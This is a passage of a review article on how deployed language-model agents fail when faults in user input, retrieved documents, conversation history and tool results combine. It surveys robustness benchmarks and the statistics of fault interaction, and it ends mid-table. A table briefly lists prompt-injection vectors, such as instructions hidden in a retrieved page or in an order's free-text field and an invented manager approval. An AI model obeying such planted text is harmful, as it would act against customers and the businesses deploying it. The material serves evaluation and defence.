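# How deployed language-model agents fail when several input faults combine

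## What reaches an agent, and what it means for faults to interact

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model converses with a user and also acts, by searching documents or calling software tools. Companies use such agents to answer customers, change bookings and pay refunds. The input is often faulty. People mistype, speech recognition software gets words wrong, a search returns last year's policy, a database times out, and occasionally someone plants text meant to mislead. Researchers usually study these faults one at a time, but a single conversation can contain several, and tests of each fault alone may not predict their combined effect. Whether that effect is worse than expected depends on the rule used to set the expectation.

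### One refund request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop with 50 products, 1,000 orders and a written policy for the agent to follow. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a steel water bottle that cost $54.04. The agent has to establish from her message who she is, by email address or by name and postcode, and which order she means. If she mistypes the order number, the shop's software will probably report that no such order exists, which does little harm. But if the mistyped number matches another of her orders, the agent may carry on with the wrong one.

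Next the agent needs the rules. The shop takes back only delivered orders, and the money must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Yao and colleagues put the whole policy into the agent's standing instructions. A large firm has too many documents for that, so its agent relies on retrieval, in which a search fetches documents and places them in the model's input. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends the shop test to a bank with 698 documents. The average task there depends on 18.6 of them, and 51 of the tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that fetches the wrong page can miss a rule or never learn that the tool it needs exists. Even the right page can be out of date. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an old policy document that leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund the current rules prohibit.

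The agent then asks Davis to confirm and calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the payment method. At this step the agent relies on the tool's description, which it read beforehand, and on the result the tool returns. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) lists ways results can go wrong, including timeouts, truncated responses, stale data and empty answers. If a stale record still shows "processed" for a bottle that arrived yesterday, the agent will refuse a valid return.

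Finally, the agent replies that the return is under way. The reply is output, but it stays in the conversation, so the agent reads it as input on the next turn. A wrong amount in the reply can mislead the agent as well as the customer.

Text therefore reaches the agent through four input channels, and Xu and colleagues sort their experiments by nearly the same four. A fault, or perturbation, is any change to what arrives through one of these channels.

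| Input channel | Noise | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | A mistyped order number | A false story written to obtain a refund |
| Retrieved documents and policies | An outdated or irrelevant page | An instruction hidden in a page |
| Earlier conversation | A summary that omits the customer's choice of gift card | An invented earlier approval by a manager |
| Tool descriptions and results | A timeout, or a stale order record | An instruction hidden in a free-text field of the order |

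Noise means faults that nobody chose in order to make the agent fail. Adversarial text is text that somebody wrote or selected for that purpose, and it becomes a prompt injection when the agent treats it as an instruction. The same words can be either, depending on whether someone chose them to cause a failure. The distinction matters for measurement because noise occurs with some frequency. If one typo in a hundred makes the agent fail, the shop can expect about one failure per hundred typos, but an attacker who finds that typo can send it every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) accordingly measures only natural variation and incidental faults and leaves out attacks, so a good score on its tests is no evidence of safety against a hostile user.

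### Clean runs and perturbed runs

To learn what a fault does, a tester has the agent attempt the same task with and without it. The difference between the clean run and the perturbed run can be attributed to the fault only if everything else stayed the same. This is hard to ensure in a conversation, because the customer has to respond to whatever the agent asks. Yao and colleagues use a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer from a script the agent never sees. In Davis's script, she also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair, will take whichever option saves more money if the shop allows only one, and is sad, in debt and very brief. The simulator writes new wording for her messages on each attempt. How closely simulators resemble real customers is a separate empirical question.

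Scoring is mechanical and requires no human judgement. At the end of the conversation, the only change in the shop's database must be the return of the bottle, refunded to Davis's credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the two sums she asked about, 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without asking for confirmation.

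The share of attempts that succeed is the success rate, and it conceals a difference that customers would notice. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. One solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and never solves the other 40. The other has a 60% chance at every task on every attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that k repeated attempts at the same task all succeed, to tell such agents apart. With k = 4 the dependable agent scores 0.60 and the erratic one 0.6⁴, or 0.13. In practice the tester runs each task n times, counts c successes, and computes

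pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. Six successes in eight attempts give 15/70, or 0.21, for k = 4. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense when a program can check the attempts and keep the good one. A customer gets one attempt.

Gupta points out that pass^k equals the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k only if the attempts are independent. When pass^k is averaged over many tasks, the tasks must also be equally hard, and they usually are not. In the simulated bank, the best single-attempt rate was 25.52%. The fourth power of that rate is only 0.4%, but the best pass^4 that Shi and colleagues measured was 13.40%. Even without added faults, the agents evidently solved some tasks fairly dependably and others almost never.

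A perturbed run is a useful test of robustness only if the perturbation is task-preserving, meaning that it leaves the goal unchanged and the task solvable. If a fault deletes the order number and the customer cannot supply it, no agent could succeed, so we learn nothing about robustness from the failure. Xu and colleagues use a separate language model to verify that an edit changes exactly one input, keeps the goal, leaves at least one path to success and produces a task that still runs. If the edit removes information, the simulated user must be able to provide it on request. For rewordings, Gupta requires that the correct end state stay the same.

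Designers can easily fail this requirement without noticing. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added artificial typos to standard test questions and had members of their team compare the results with the originals. The meaning and key information both survived in 88.3% of prompts at the lightest setting and 63.3% at the heaviest. Some of the drop in scores at the heaviest setting therefore comes from damaged questions, but it is impossible to tell how much from the scores alone. Tasks without added faults need checking too. Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failures by hand and found that 4 came from a typo or an ambiguity in the simulated customer's script.

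### Chained faults and joint faults

Suppose a typo in Davis's message makes the search return the page on exchanges, and the agent then applies the exchange rules to her return. These are chained faults, in which one causes the next, and the tester introduced only the first. Agents are prone to them because they work in steps. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that a failure can propagate across steps or trigger recovery. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which one model succeeded on the clean task and failed after a single perturbation. In 13 of them, the first visible mistake was that the agent accepted a corrupted value as correct and based its later steps and its answer on it. Because the sample covers only one model's failures and excludes every case in which the agent recovered, it can't be used to estimate how often agents in general pass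 errors on.

Faults are joint when neither causes the other, as when Davis mistypes a word and the shop's library also contains an outdated policy. A tester can apply joint faults separately or together. They interact if their combined effect differs from what their separate effects predict. Testing for this takes four conditions: neither fault, the typo alone, the outdated policy alone, and both. In a chain, the typo's measured effect already includes the harm from the wrong page, so treating the page as a second fault would count that harm twice.

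A tester can measure how much of a chain's damage passes through one link by repairing only that link, for instance by keeping the typo but supplying the right page. Shi and colleagues did something similar, without a typo, when they gave agents the documents each task required. The best success rate was still only 39.69%, so bad retrieval cannot fully explain the failures in their bank.

Logs from deployed agents are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody controlled the conditions. For example, an overloaded server may cause both a timeout and a stale record in the same minute. A log that shows only that the two faults occurred together cannot establish whether one led to the other.

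### Three rules for the expected effect

An agent might succeed in 90% of clean runs, 80% of runs with fault A, 70% with fault B and 55% with both. Is 55% lower than we would expect from the separate effects?

| Rule | Calculation | Predicted success | Observed 0.55 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the losses | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.20 | 0.60 | worse by 0.05 |
| Multiply the survival ratios | 0.90 × (0.80/0.90) × (0.70/0.90) | 0.62 | worse by 0.07 |
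| Add on the log-odds scale | odds of 9 × (4/9) × (2.33/9) = 1.04 | 0.51 | better by 0.04 |

The log-odds calculation uses the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Success rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 correspond to odds of 9, 4 and 2.33. Fault A therefore multiplies the clean odds by 4/9, and fault B multiplies them by 2.33/9. Adding the two effects on the log-odds is the same as multiplying the clean odds by both factors, which gives odds of 1.04 and a success rate of 1.04/2.04, or 0.51.

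So with the same four numbers, the faults aggravate each other under the additive and multiplicative rules but partly offset each other under the log-odds rule. All three calculations are correct, so a claim that two faults interact has a definite meaning only if it names the rule.

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) work through data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.0011 for people with neither exposure, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. The combined risk is about 30 cases per thousand people higher than it would be if the separate effects added, but only 0.78 times what it would be if the separate risk ratios multiplied. They also state that if both factors have some effect, there must be interaction on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales, so finding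 an interaction establishes almost nothing unless the scale is specified.

Published results on language models show the same reversal. Liu and colleagues combined their typos with a rewriting of the questions in the style of second-language English. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% on clean questions, 71.7% after the Arabic-informed rewriting, 91.0% with heavy typos and 64.6% with both. Adding the losses predicts 65.9% and multiplying the ratios predicts 67.4%, so the model did slightly worse than either rule predicts. It did far better than the 45.9% predicted by the log-odds rule. Liu and colleagues use the additive rule and find no uniform pattern. LLaMA-3-8B lost about 11 points less than the sum of the separate losses on a multiple-choice knowledge test, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than the sum on a test of conversation. These results cover joint faults only in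 question-answering tests without tools.

"Multiplicative" is itself ambiguous, because either failure rates or success rates can be multiplied. In the worked example, fault A doubles the failure rate from 0.10 to 0.20 and fault B triples it to 0.30. Multiplying failures predicts a sixfold rate of 0.60, which leaves a success rate of 0.40, so the example's 0.55 now looks much better than expected. VanderWeele and Knol multiply the risk of the bad outcome in their cancer example, while Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) multiply success rates in *MedDialBench*. They had five language models interview simulated patients who were difficult in one or two ways, then divided the observed accuracy by the multiplicative prediction. They label a ratio below 1 "super-additive", although that name suggests a comparison with an additive prediction.

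In this study, diagnostic accuracy averaged over the five models was 78.8% with cooperative patients, 56.5% with patients who made up symptoms, 68.9% with patients who withheld information and 40.2% with patients who did both. For the combination, the additive rule predicts 46.6%, the multiplicative rule 49.4% and the log-odds rule 43.6%. The observed figure is lower than all three, which makes it better evidence that the faults aggravate each other than a result that depends on the choice of rule. Incoherent speech did no harm on its own, with average accuracy at 81.2%, but adding it to invented symptoms lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 40.9%. Testing each fault separately would have missed this effect.

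When the rules disagree, the choice should depend on the purpose. Addition is the natural rule for a shop that wants to know how many refunds will go wrong. In the worked example, a thousand conversations with both faults produce 450 failures, where addition predicts 400. VanderWeele and Knol recommend the additive scale for public health on much the same grounds. However, addition can predict impossible success rates. If two faults each cut success from 0.90 to 0.40, it predicts −0.10 for the two together. Multiplying survival ratios suits cases where each fault independently spoils a fixed share of the tasks the agent would otherwise solve. The log-odds rule never predicts a rate below 0 or above 1, and it is built into logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, stress that the right scale cannot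 be determined from data, and they advise evaluating both the additive and the multiplicative one.

Sample size is also a severe obstacle. Walter and Belo note in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (2023) that medical trials of two treatments at once are often too small to detect interactions. The same arithmetic applies to agents. With 100 independent runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the additive interaction in the worked example is about 0.08, larger than the effect of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, half the effect, would take about 1,100 runs per condition.

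### Failures that cancel in the average

All of these rules work on averages, and an average can match its prediction even when some tasks switch from success to failure and others from failure to success. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) defines two terms for these cases. An emergent failure is a task that succeeds under each fault alone but fails when the faults are combined. A compensated success is a task that fails under at least one fault alone but succeeds under the combination. Six invented tasks, all of which succeed in the clean run, illustrate the effect.

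| Task | Fault A alone | Fault B alone | Both faults | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | success | success | |
| 2 | success | success | success | |
| 3 | success | success | success | |
| 4 | success | success | failure | emergent failure |
| 5 | failure | success | success | compensated success |
| 6 | success | failure | failure | |

Each fault alone makes the agent fail one of the six tasks. Adding these losses predicts four successes under both faults, which matches the observed result, so the interaction is zero by that rule. Yet two of the six tasks had outcomes that the single-fault results would not predict. Task 5 is one of them, and its outcome could plausibly arise in practice. For example, an outdated policy alone might lead the agent to approve a forbidden refund. If the order record is also truncated, the agent might notice that something is wrong, search again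 and find the current policy.

This kind of cancellation occurs in real measurements. Sawada and Kasahara tested models that control simulated robot arms, so their evidence on joint faults comes from a neighbouring field rather than from conversation. They ran 400 fixed starting situations under six faults, including bad lighting, a shifted camera and a reworded instruction, first one at a time and then all together. For the model OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.50% of situations were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. The net difference was only 0.25 percentage points, although 27.25% of outcomes had changed. Because the combined condition always contained all six faults, the experiment cannot show which ones were responsible.

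Luo and colleagues report the corresponding count for their medical interviews. They consider cases that a model diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and with each of two difficult behaviours alone. When the two behaviours were combined, between 35% and 44% of these cases failed if one behaviour was inventing symptoms, and 11% to 16% failed if neither was. The pairs without invented symptoms caused these failures even though they did no more harm on average than the multiplicative rule predicts.

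Some of those failures are probably due to luck. Luo and colleagues held one conversation per case and condition, and a language model's output varies from run to run. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the input, would pass with fault A alone, pass with fault B alone and fail with both in about 8% of tasks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Each of these would look like an emergent failure. Repeating each task in every condition can separate luck from a real change in the success rate. Eight attempts in each of four conditions come to 32 conversations per task.

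## Typing errors and speech transcripts: the HIVE experiments

Customers who type their requests sometimes hit the wrong key. When they dictate, the software may write down every "um", or tidy the sentence and change its structure. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes lower a language model's performance.

Hu and colleagues' test suite, HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), applies seventeen kinds of change to the wording of standard test questions. The questions came from three collections of school arithmetic, one of Python programming and two of multiple choice. Five open models answered them, all small by current standards at 7 to 14 billion parameters. The team scored 550,000 answers and compared each with the same model's answer to the unaltered question. Each altered question had only one kind of change, so the main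 results concern single faults.

### Seventeen changes to one question

In one of the arithmetic questions, Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week, each with 30 sheets, and the model has to work out how many sheets he uses in a month.

| Change | Example | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Keyboard** | | |
| Random letter replaces the right one | "pazer" for "paper" | −5.9% |
| Neighbouring key replaces the right one | "paoer" for "paper" | −5.0% |
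| Two letters swapped | "sehets" for "sheets" | −2.8% |
| Extra neighbouring key struck | "pasd" for "pad" | −2.1% |
| Letter doubled | "papper" for "paper" | −1.4% |
| Space missed | "aweek" for "a week" | −0.9% |
| **Voice: spoken forms** | | |
| Speech compressed into a short question | "How many sheets does Miguel use in a month if..." | −24.1% |
| Speech tidied by Llama, order kept | "If Miguel uses two pads of paper every week, and..." | −8.1% |
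| Speech tidied by Qwen, order kept | The same for this question | −7.0% |
| Casual speech, fillers deleted | "so, if Miguel, uses two pads of paper" | −7.6% |
| Casual speech | "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads" | −7.4% |
| Prepared speech | "So, Miguel uses two pads of paper each week." | −4.1% |
| **Voice: one feature of a transcript** | | |
| Fillers added to the written question | "Um, Miguel uses 2 pads um, of paper" | −4.4% |
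| Capitals and punctuation removed | "miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week if" | −2.7% |
| Numbers written as words | "two pads" for "2 pads" | −2.0% |
| Similar-sounding words | "a weak" for "a week" | −0.4% |
| Small words dropped | "30 sheets on pad" | −0.2% |

A language model, usually Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the spoken versions and the rewrites without any recorded speech, so they contain hesitations and rambling sentences but not the mistakes of a real speech recogniser. Simple rules produced the other changes. The keyboard rules never change numbers, so the correct answer stays the same.

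The percentages are relative to clean accuracy, which averaged 59.0%, so a 10% loss would take a model from 59% to about 53%. Keyboard errors lowered accuracy by 3.0% on average, and the six spoken forms lowered it by 9.7%, or 6.2 percentage points. Much of the loss from spoken forms comes from the compressing rewrite, without which the average is 6.8%.

That rewrite also often changes the task. A judge model rated only 73% of the compressed questions as equivalent to the originals. On that 73%, the loss was 14.9% instead of 24.1%. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which also produced the rewrites, so it may have missed some questions whose meaning had changed.

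### Answers that change for no reason

Hu and colleagues also scored the same clean questions twice. In 7.5% of cases the result flipped between right and wrong, even though the models always chose the most probable next word. The computer processes questions in batches and does not always add numbers in the same order. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

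Flips in opposite directions largely cancel in an average over thousands of answers, so small effects can still be detected in the table above. Individual answers are much less informative. If half the flips go from right to wrong, nearly 4 answers in 100 will seem to fail because of a fault even when there was none. A count of emergent failures based on single runs will include some of these.

### Fillers and rambling sentences

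Removing fillers such as "um" from casual speech did not recover any of the lost accuracy. The loss was 4.8 points without the fillers and 4.6 points with them. Adding fillers to a written question, however, lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

These figures approximate a test of two combined faults, fillers and the structure of casual speech. Adding the separate losses predicts a combined loss of 7.4 points. The multiplicative and log-odds rules, applied to the average scores, predict 7.2 and 7.5. The observed loss is 4.6 points, so the two faults together do much less harm than any of the three rules predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the fillers in the two conditions differ in wording and position.

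Hu and colleagues read 20 arithmetic answers that Llama-3.1-8B got right from the written question and wrong from casual speech. None contained an arithmetic slip. In 11 cases the model had misinterpreted or dropped a fact, and in 5 it had lost track of the final question. In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and two DVDs have already been played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model computed 1,509 remaining plays. In the spoken version, the limit appeared in a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to both discs together and got 509. In 3 cases the rewrite had changed the question's meaning, although the judge had passed it.

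Speech transcripts hurt performance more than typing errors only when the model had to construct an answer. On arithmetic and programming, the spoken forms lowered scores by 6 to 7 points more than typing errors did, while on multiple choice the two did not differ measurably. Filling in a tool call is probably closer to constructing an answer than to choosing one from a list.

### How typos accumulate

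Hu and colleagues next varied the share of words containing errors from 6% to 100% of each question, with one to three edits in each affected word. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell steeply. With an error in every word, accuracy on one set of arithmetic questions fell by 30 to 40 points.

This is an interaction within one input channel. Suppose typos in 12% of the words count as one fault, typos in another 12% as a second, and so on, so that about eight faults fill a question. Each fault alone causes almost no loss, so all three rules predict almost no loss from all eight. Even if each caused an unnoticed loss of 2 points, the total would be only 16. A likely reason for the much larger loss is that a model uses the surrounding words to interpret a misspelt one, and at high typo rates those words are misspelt too.

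Edits also did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one edit in each of 50%. In a 100-word question that is 60 edits against 50, so the number of edits cannot explain the difference. A word with one wrong letter is usually still readable in context, but a word with three may not be. Some of the steep fall probably comes from questions that nobody could read. In the typo experiment by Liu and colleagues, the heaviest setting damaged the meaning or key information of more than a third of the prompts.

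The flat stretch does not hold everywhere. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages, using typos based on each language's keyboard layout. At one typo per ten words, average scores for the models trained to follow instructions fell by between 3.7% and 9.9%, depending on the model's family and size. The largest Gemma model lost least in its family, but the largest Qwen model lost as much as the smallest. The effect also varied by language:

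| Relative loss at a 10% typo rate | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% (a gain) | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

HIVE uses only English, where models have seen the most text, so its results may be too optimistic for a shop with customers elsewhere.

Artificial typos can also understate the harm that real ones do. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model mathematics questions with typos at a 70% rate. It scored 38.8 with their artificial keyboard typos but 16.4 with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. At a 10% rate the scores were almost equal. The Wikipedia collection includes some entries that replace one real word with another, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial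 Robustness Gap Persists*, also found the Wikipedia misspellings more harmful than random punctuation. They had a model answer each question up to 25 times and took a majority vote. Voting raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4%, but the misspellings still lowered accuracy by about 8%, however many answers were counted.

### Token survival and thinking

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hu and colleagues argue that the harm depends mainly on the share of the question's original tokens that survives. Across 18 kinds of change, this share correlated with the change in accuracy at r = 0.79, but the share of new tokens correlated only weakly, at r = −0.28. The compressing rewrite kept 52.1% of the original tokens and did the most harm, while similar-sounding words kept 99.0% and did no measurable harm.

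The correlation is strong, but token loss leaves some results unexplained. Adding fillers keeps 94.7% of the tokens yet lowers the score by 2.6 points. Moving the question to the front, a control condition outside the seventeen, keeps 95.7% and lowers the score by 1.8 points. The typo results are also hard to explain. When edits changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, whereas swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. Hu and colleagues point out that swapping and doubling keep every original letter. But "sehets" presumably breaks up the token for "sheets" just as "sheots" would. And because the compressing rewrite also rearranges the facts, its result cannot show that lost tokens alone lowered the score.

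Qwen3-8B can write out its reasoning before it answers, so Hu and colleagues tested it with and without this thinking. Thinking raised its clean accuracy on 164 arithmetic questions from 78.7% to 88.4%. Each loss below is relative to the clean score in the same mode.

| Change | Points lost without thinking | Points lost with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter | 7.3 | none measurable |
| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
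| Added fillers | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressing rewrite | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that thinking repairs changes that leave the original tokens in place. This fits poorly with their own account, because a random letter destroys tokens and thinking repaired that damage completely. It seems more likely that thinking helps when the model can work out the original from context. In a question about writing pads, "pazer" can only be "paper", but the model can't recover a fact that a rewrite has dropped. This doesn't explain the results for casual speech, which usually keeps all the facts. Each of the 164 questions is worth 0.6 points, so only large differences deserve much weight.

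Extra reasoning can even do harm with other faults. *Lost in the Noise* reports that more computation at answering time made results worse when the input contained distracting material. Light retraining did not solve the problem in HIVE either. The settings strong enough to close the gap for casual speech did so by lowering Llama-3.1-8B's clean accuracy from 60.9% to 58.0%.

### From test questions to agents

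HIVE contains no conversations, tools or document search that a typo could disrupt. Its models are much weaker than those behind many commercial assistants, and *GSM-Noise* found closed models more robust than open ones to noise in school mathematics. The sizes of the losses therefore do not carry over to deployed agents. An agent can also ask the customer what a garbled word means, which no HIVE model could do.

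However, HIVE leaves out mistyped numbers, which are among the most dangerous typos an agent can receive. Hu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both exclude numbers from the keyboard errors they introduce. Skill at reading misspelt words would not help an agent notice a wrong digit in Mei Davis's order number.

A study of a shopping assistant gives some support to the finding that ordinary typos do little harm. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PQR*, built an automatic search for realistic customer questions that the assistant answers badly. They say that changing characters alone is often not enough to make it fail, but they give no rate. The assistant runs on Qwen3-8B, one of the HIVE models, so this is not evidence about stronger ones. Their remark is consistent with the HIVE results, because if typos lower performance by about 3% on average, most of them cause no failure.

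In one example from Lu and colleagues, a shopper asked, "How many audo inputs and can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The assistant answered both parts despite the two typos. When the search also deleted "and", the assistant gave the number of inputs and ignored the connector. This doesn't establish an emergent failure, because Lu and colleagues report no run with "and" deleted and the words spelled correctly. The deletion may have been enough on its own, especially as it makes the sentence hard to read as two questions.

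Changes to wording appear to affect answers more than changes to layout. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics and on questions that draw on several documents, with each model answering once by reasoning step by step and once by alternating between reasoning and actions. When the edits were matched for size, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or adding an irrelevant sentence. None of these edits is a typo, so the study does not compare the effects of spelling and meaning. It also counts every changed answer, whether or not it was correct.

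The size of the gap is uncertain. Without the Qwen models, it falls to 11.1 points. Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap would appear when capable models face manageable tasks, but it was only about 1 point on a new model reserved for testing that prediction. When a second judge model re-evaluated a sample of the answers, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations of model, task and method. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) does include character errors. Editing 10% of the input lowered performance on security tasks by less than 5%, while paraphrased or subtly altered text lowered it much more. Some of those alterations introduced misleading context, so part of the larger drop may be due to changes in the tasks themselves.

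For speech, *SpeechGym* (2026) tested a working agent on the same customer-service tasks by text and by voice, with the same tools and databases. The agent's tool error rate was 26% by text and 42% by voice. These are chained faults, in which the agent mishears a detail and then passes it to a tool. Better transcription might not remove the whole difference. *From Text to Voice* (2026) examined cases in which a model made the right tool call from text but failed on the same request as audio. Many of the errors were about whether to use a tool at all, not just which details to pass to it.

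The number of wrong words is a poor guide to this kind of harm. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) notes that a single misrecognised word may be harmless or may change a quantity, a destination or a "not". In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 32 hours of human speech to compare how well a computer-use agent's task completion was predicted by the number of transcription errors and by how much of the information needed for the task survived. The second measure's correlation with task completion was stronger by 0.246, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

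## Corrupting one input at a time: AgentNoiseBench and AgentPerturb

Unlike the models in HIVE, an agent also reads tool results, instructions and earlier conversation, which can contain errors other than misspellings. Two benchmarks from 2026 introduce such errors while an agent works through a multi-step task. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) corrupts either the user's words or the tool results. *AgentPerturb* (Xu and colleagues, October 2026) covers four input channels.

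AgentNoiseBench and AgentPerturb provide evidence about single faults, but neither measures whether faults in different channels interact. Xu and colleagues changed one channel per run, and Wang and colleagues report user noise and tool noise separately.

### Fault types from real conversations

Wang and colleagues labelled and counted the faults in many logged conversations between users and agents, then kept the types that were common and damaging to the interaction. In their example, a passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the correct record shows an economy ticket with one bag.

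| User noise | Example | Tool noise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Does not mention the reservation | Failure | "Service unavailable" |
| Contradictory | Thinks the answer is one or three | Incomplete | Cabin class missing |
| Redundant | Asks the same thing twice | Wrong | First class, three bags |
| Off topic | Also asks about meals and seats | Misleading | A note that extra bags often travel free |
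| Probing limits | Asks to bring one bag too many | Redundant | Log numbers and timestamps |

A language model wrote the faults into the tasks. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised its instructions to lower the score of a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, as far as possible while keeping every task solvable. They then used the final instructions unchanged for all the models. The types of fault are natural, but the wording is adversarial because the procedure selected it to cause failures. The results therefore reflect difficult versions of each fault, which probably do more harm than typical ones.

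The requirement that tasks stay solvable is also hard to check. The false record of a first-class ticket with three bags contains no sign of the error. An agent could discover the error only by repeating the lookup and getting a different answer, or by finding the ticket somewhere else.

### Tool noise and user noise

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, some both with and without thinking, and ran each task four times. The tasks came from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench's simulated shop and airline; VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery; and two sets of search questions. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, with drops of 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-Bench and 16.8% on the search questions, which had only tool noise.

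Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. Averaging their scores over all the model settings gives a more mixed picture:

| | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |

On τ²-Bench, tool noise lowered scores by about three times as many points as user noise, but on VitaBench the two lowered scores by nearly the same amount. Wang and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a model can use its knowledge of language to repair a muddled request, whereas a tool result is often its only evidence about the world. This is plausible, and it would explain why outright tool failures did the most harm. However, they did not test it, and it doesn't explain why the gap nearly disappears on VitaBench. The user noise may also have been milder, since no common scale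 exists for comparing the size of a fault in a request with the size of a fault in a tool result.

The detailed results also contain inconsistencies that make finer comparisons unreliable. In the airline tasks, 15 of 16 models have identical scores with ambiguous requests and with misleading tool results. This is almost certainly a copying error, since two different faults are very unlikely to produce the same 15 scores. On the delivery tasks, o3's clean score is 39.0% in the user-noise results but 53.7% in the tool-noise results. It scored 56.0% with redundant requests, so redundancy appears to have helped by 17 points or by only 2.3, depending on which clean score we use.

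*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also found that faults in tools do more harm than typos and rewordings. It tested 21 mostly small models on requests that needed a tool call, using 22 types of fault based on bug reports from real agent software or on published studies. Typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40%, and errors returned by the tool by about 30%. The returned errors affected only the first call, and a model received full credit if it retried correctly.

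### Faults in the middle of a task

Wang and colleagues also compared noise introduced early, midway and late in a task. For most models, noise in the middle did the most harm. They suggest that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but midway it relies on the information it has gathered and accepts a false signal as fact.

Their closest evidence for this is entropy, which is high when a model is unsure what to write next. In clean runs, entropy fell as the task went on, so the agents became more certain towards the end. If certainty were the only factor, late faults would do the most harm, so their explanation also depends on late choices being constrained, which they did not test. Another possibility is that agents tend to look up the decisive records midway, so faults there corrupt more important information. A tester could separate these explanations by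 delivering the same false record at different points in the same task.

### Four channels and three kinds of fault

Xu and colleagues corrupted four channels: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the earlier conversation and the tool descriptions. In each, they removed needed information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect, which gives twelve combinations. They corrupted what the agent reads about a tool before using it, while Wang and colleagues corrupted what the tool returned.

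The model that wrote the "incorrect" faults had instructions to misspell names, change naming conventions or misdescribe a tool, but never to change the value of a number, date or amount. The results are therefore little evidence of how agents handle an order number with one wrong digit. The model also had to make changes that would mislead a careless agent but that a careful one would notice, so these faults, like those in AgentNoiseBench, are not a sample of everyday mistakes.

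Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which simulates work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves many kinds of software. Each model attempted every task once without a fault and once with each of the twelve faults. The table orders the models by their family's score on a general capability index published by Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Capability | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Loss |
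|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
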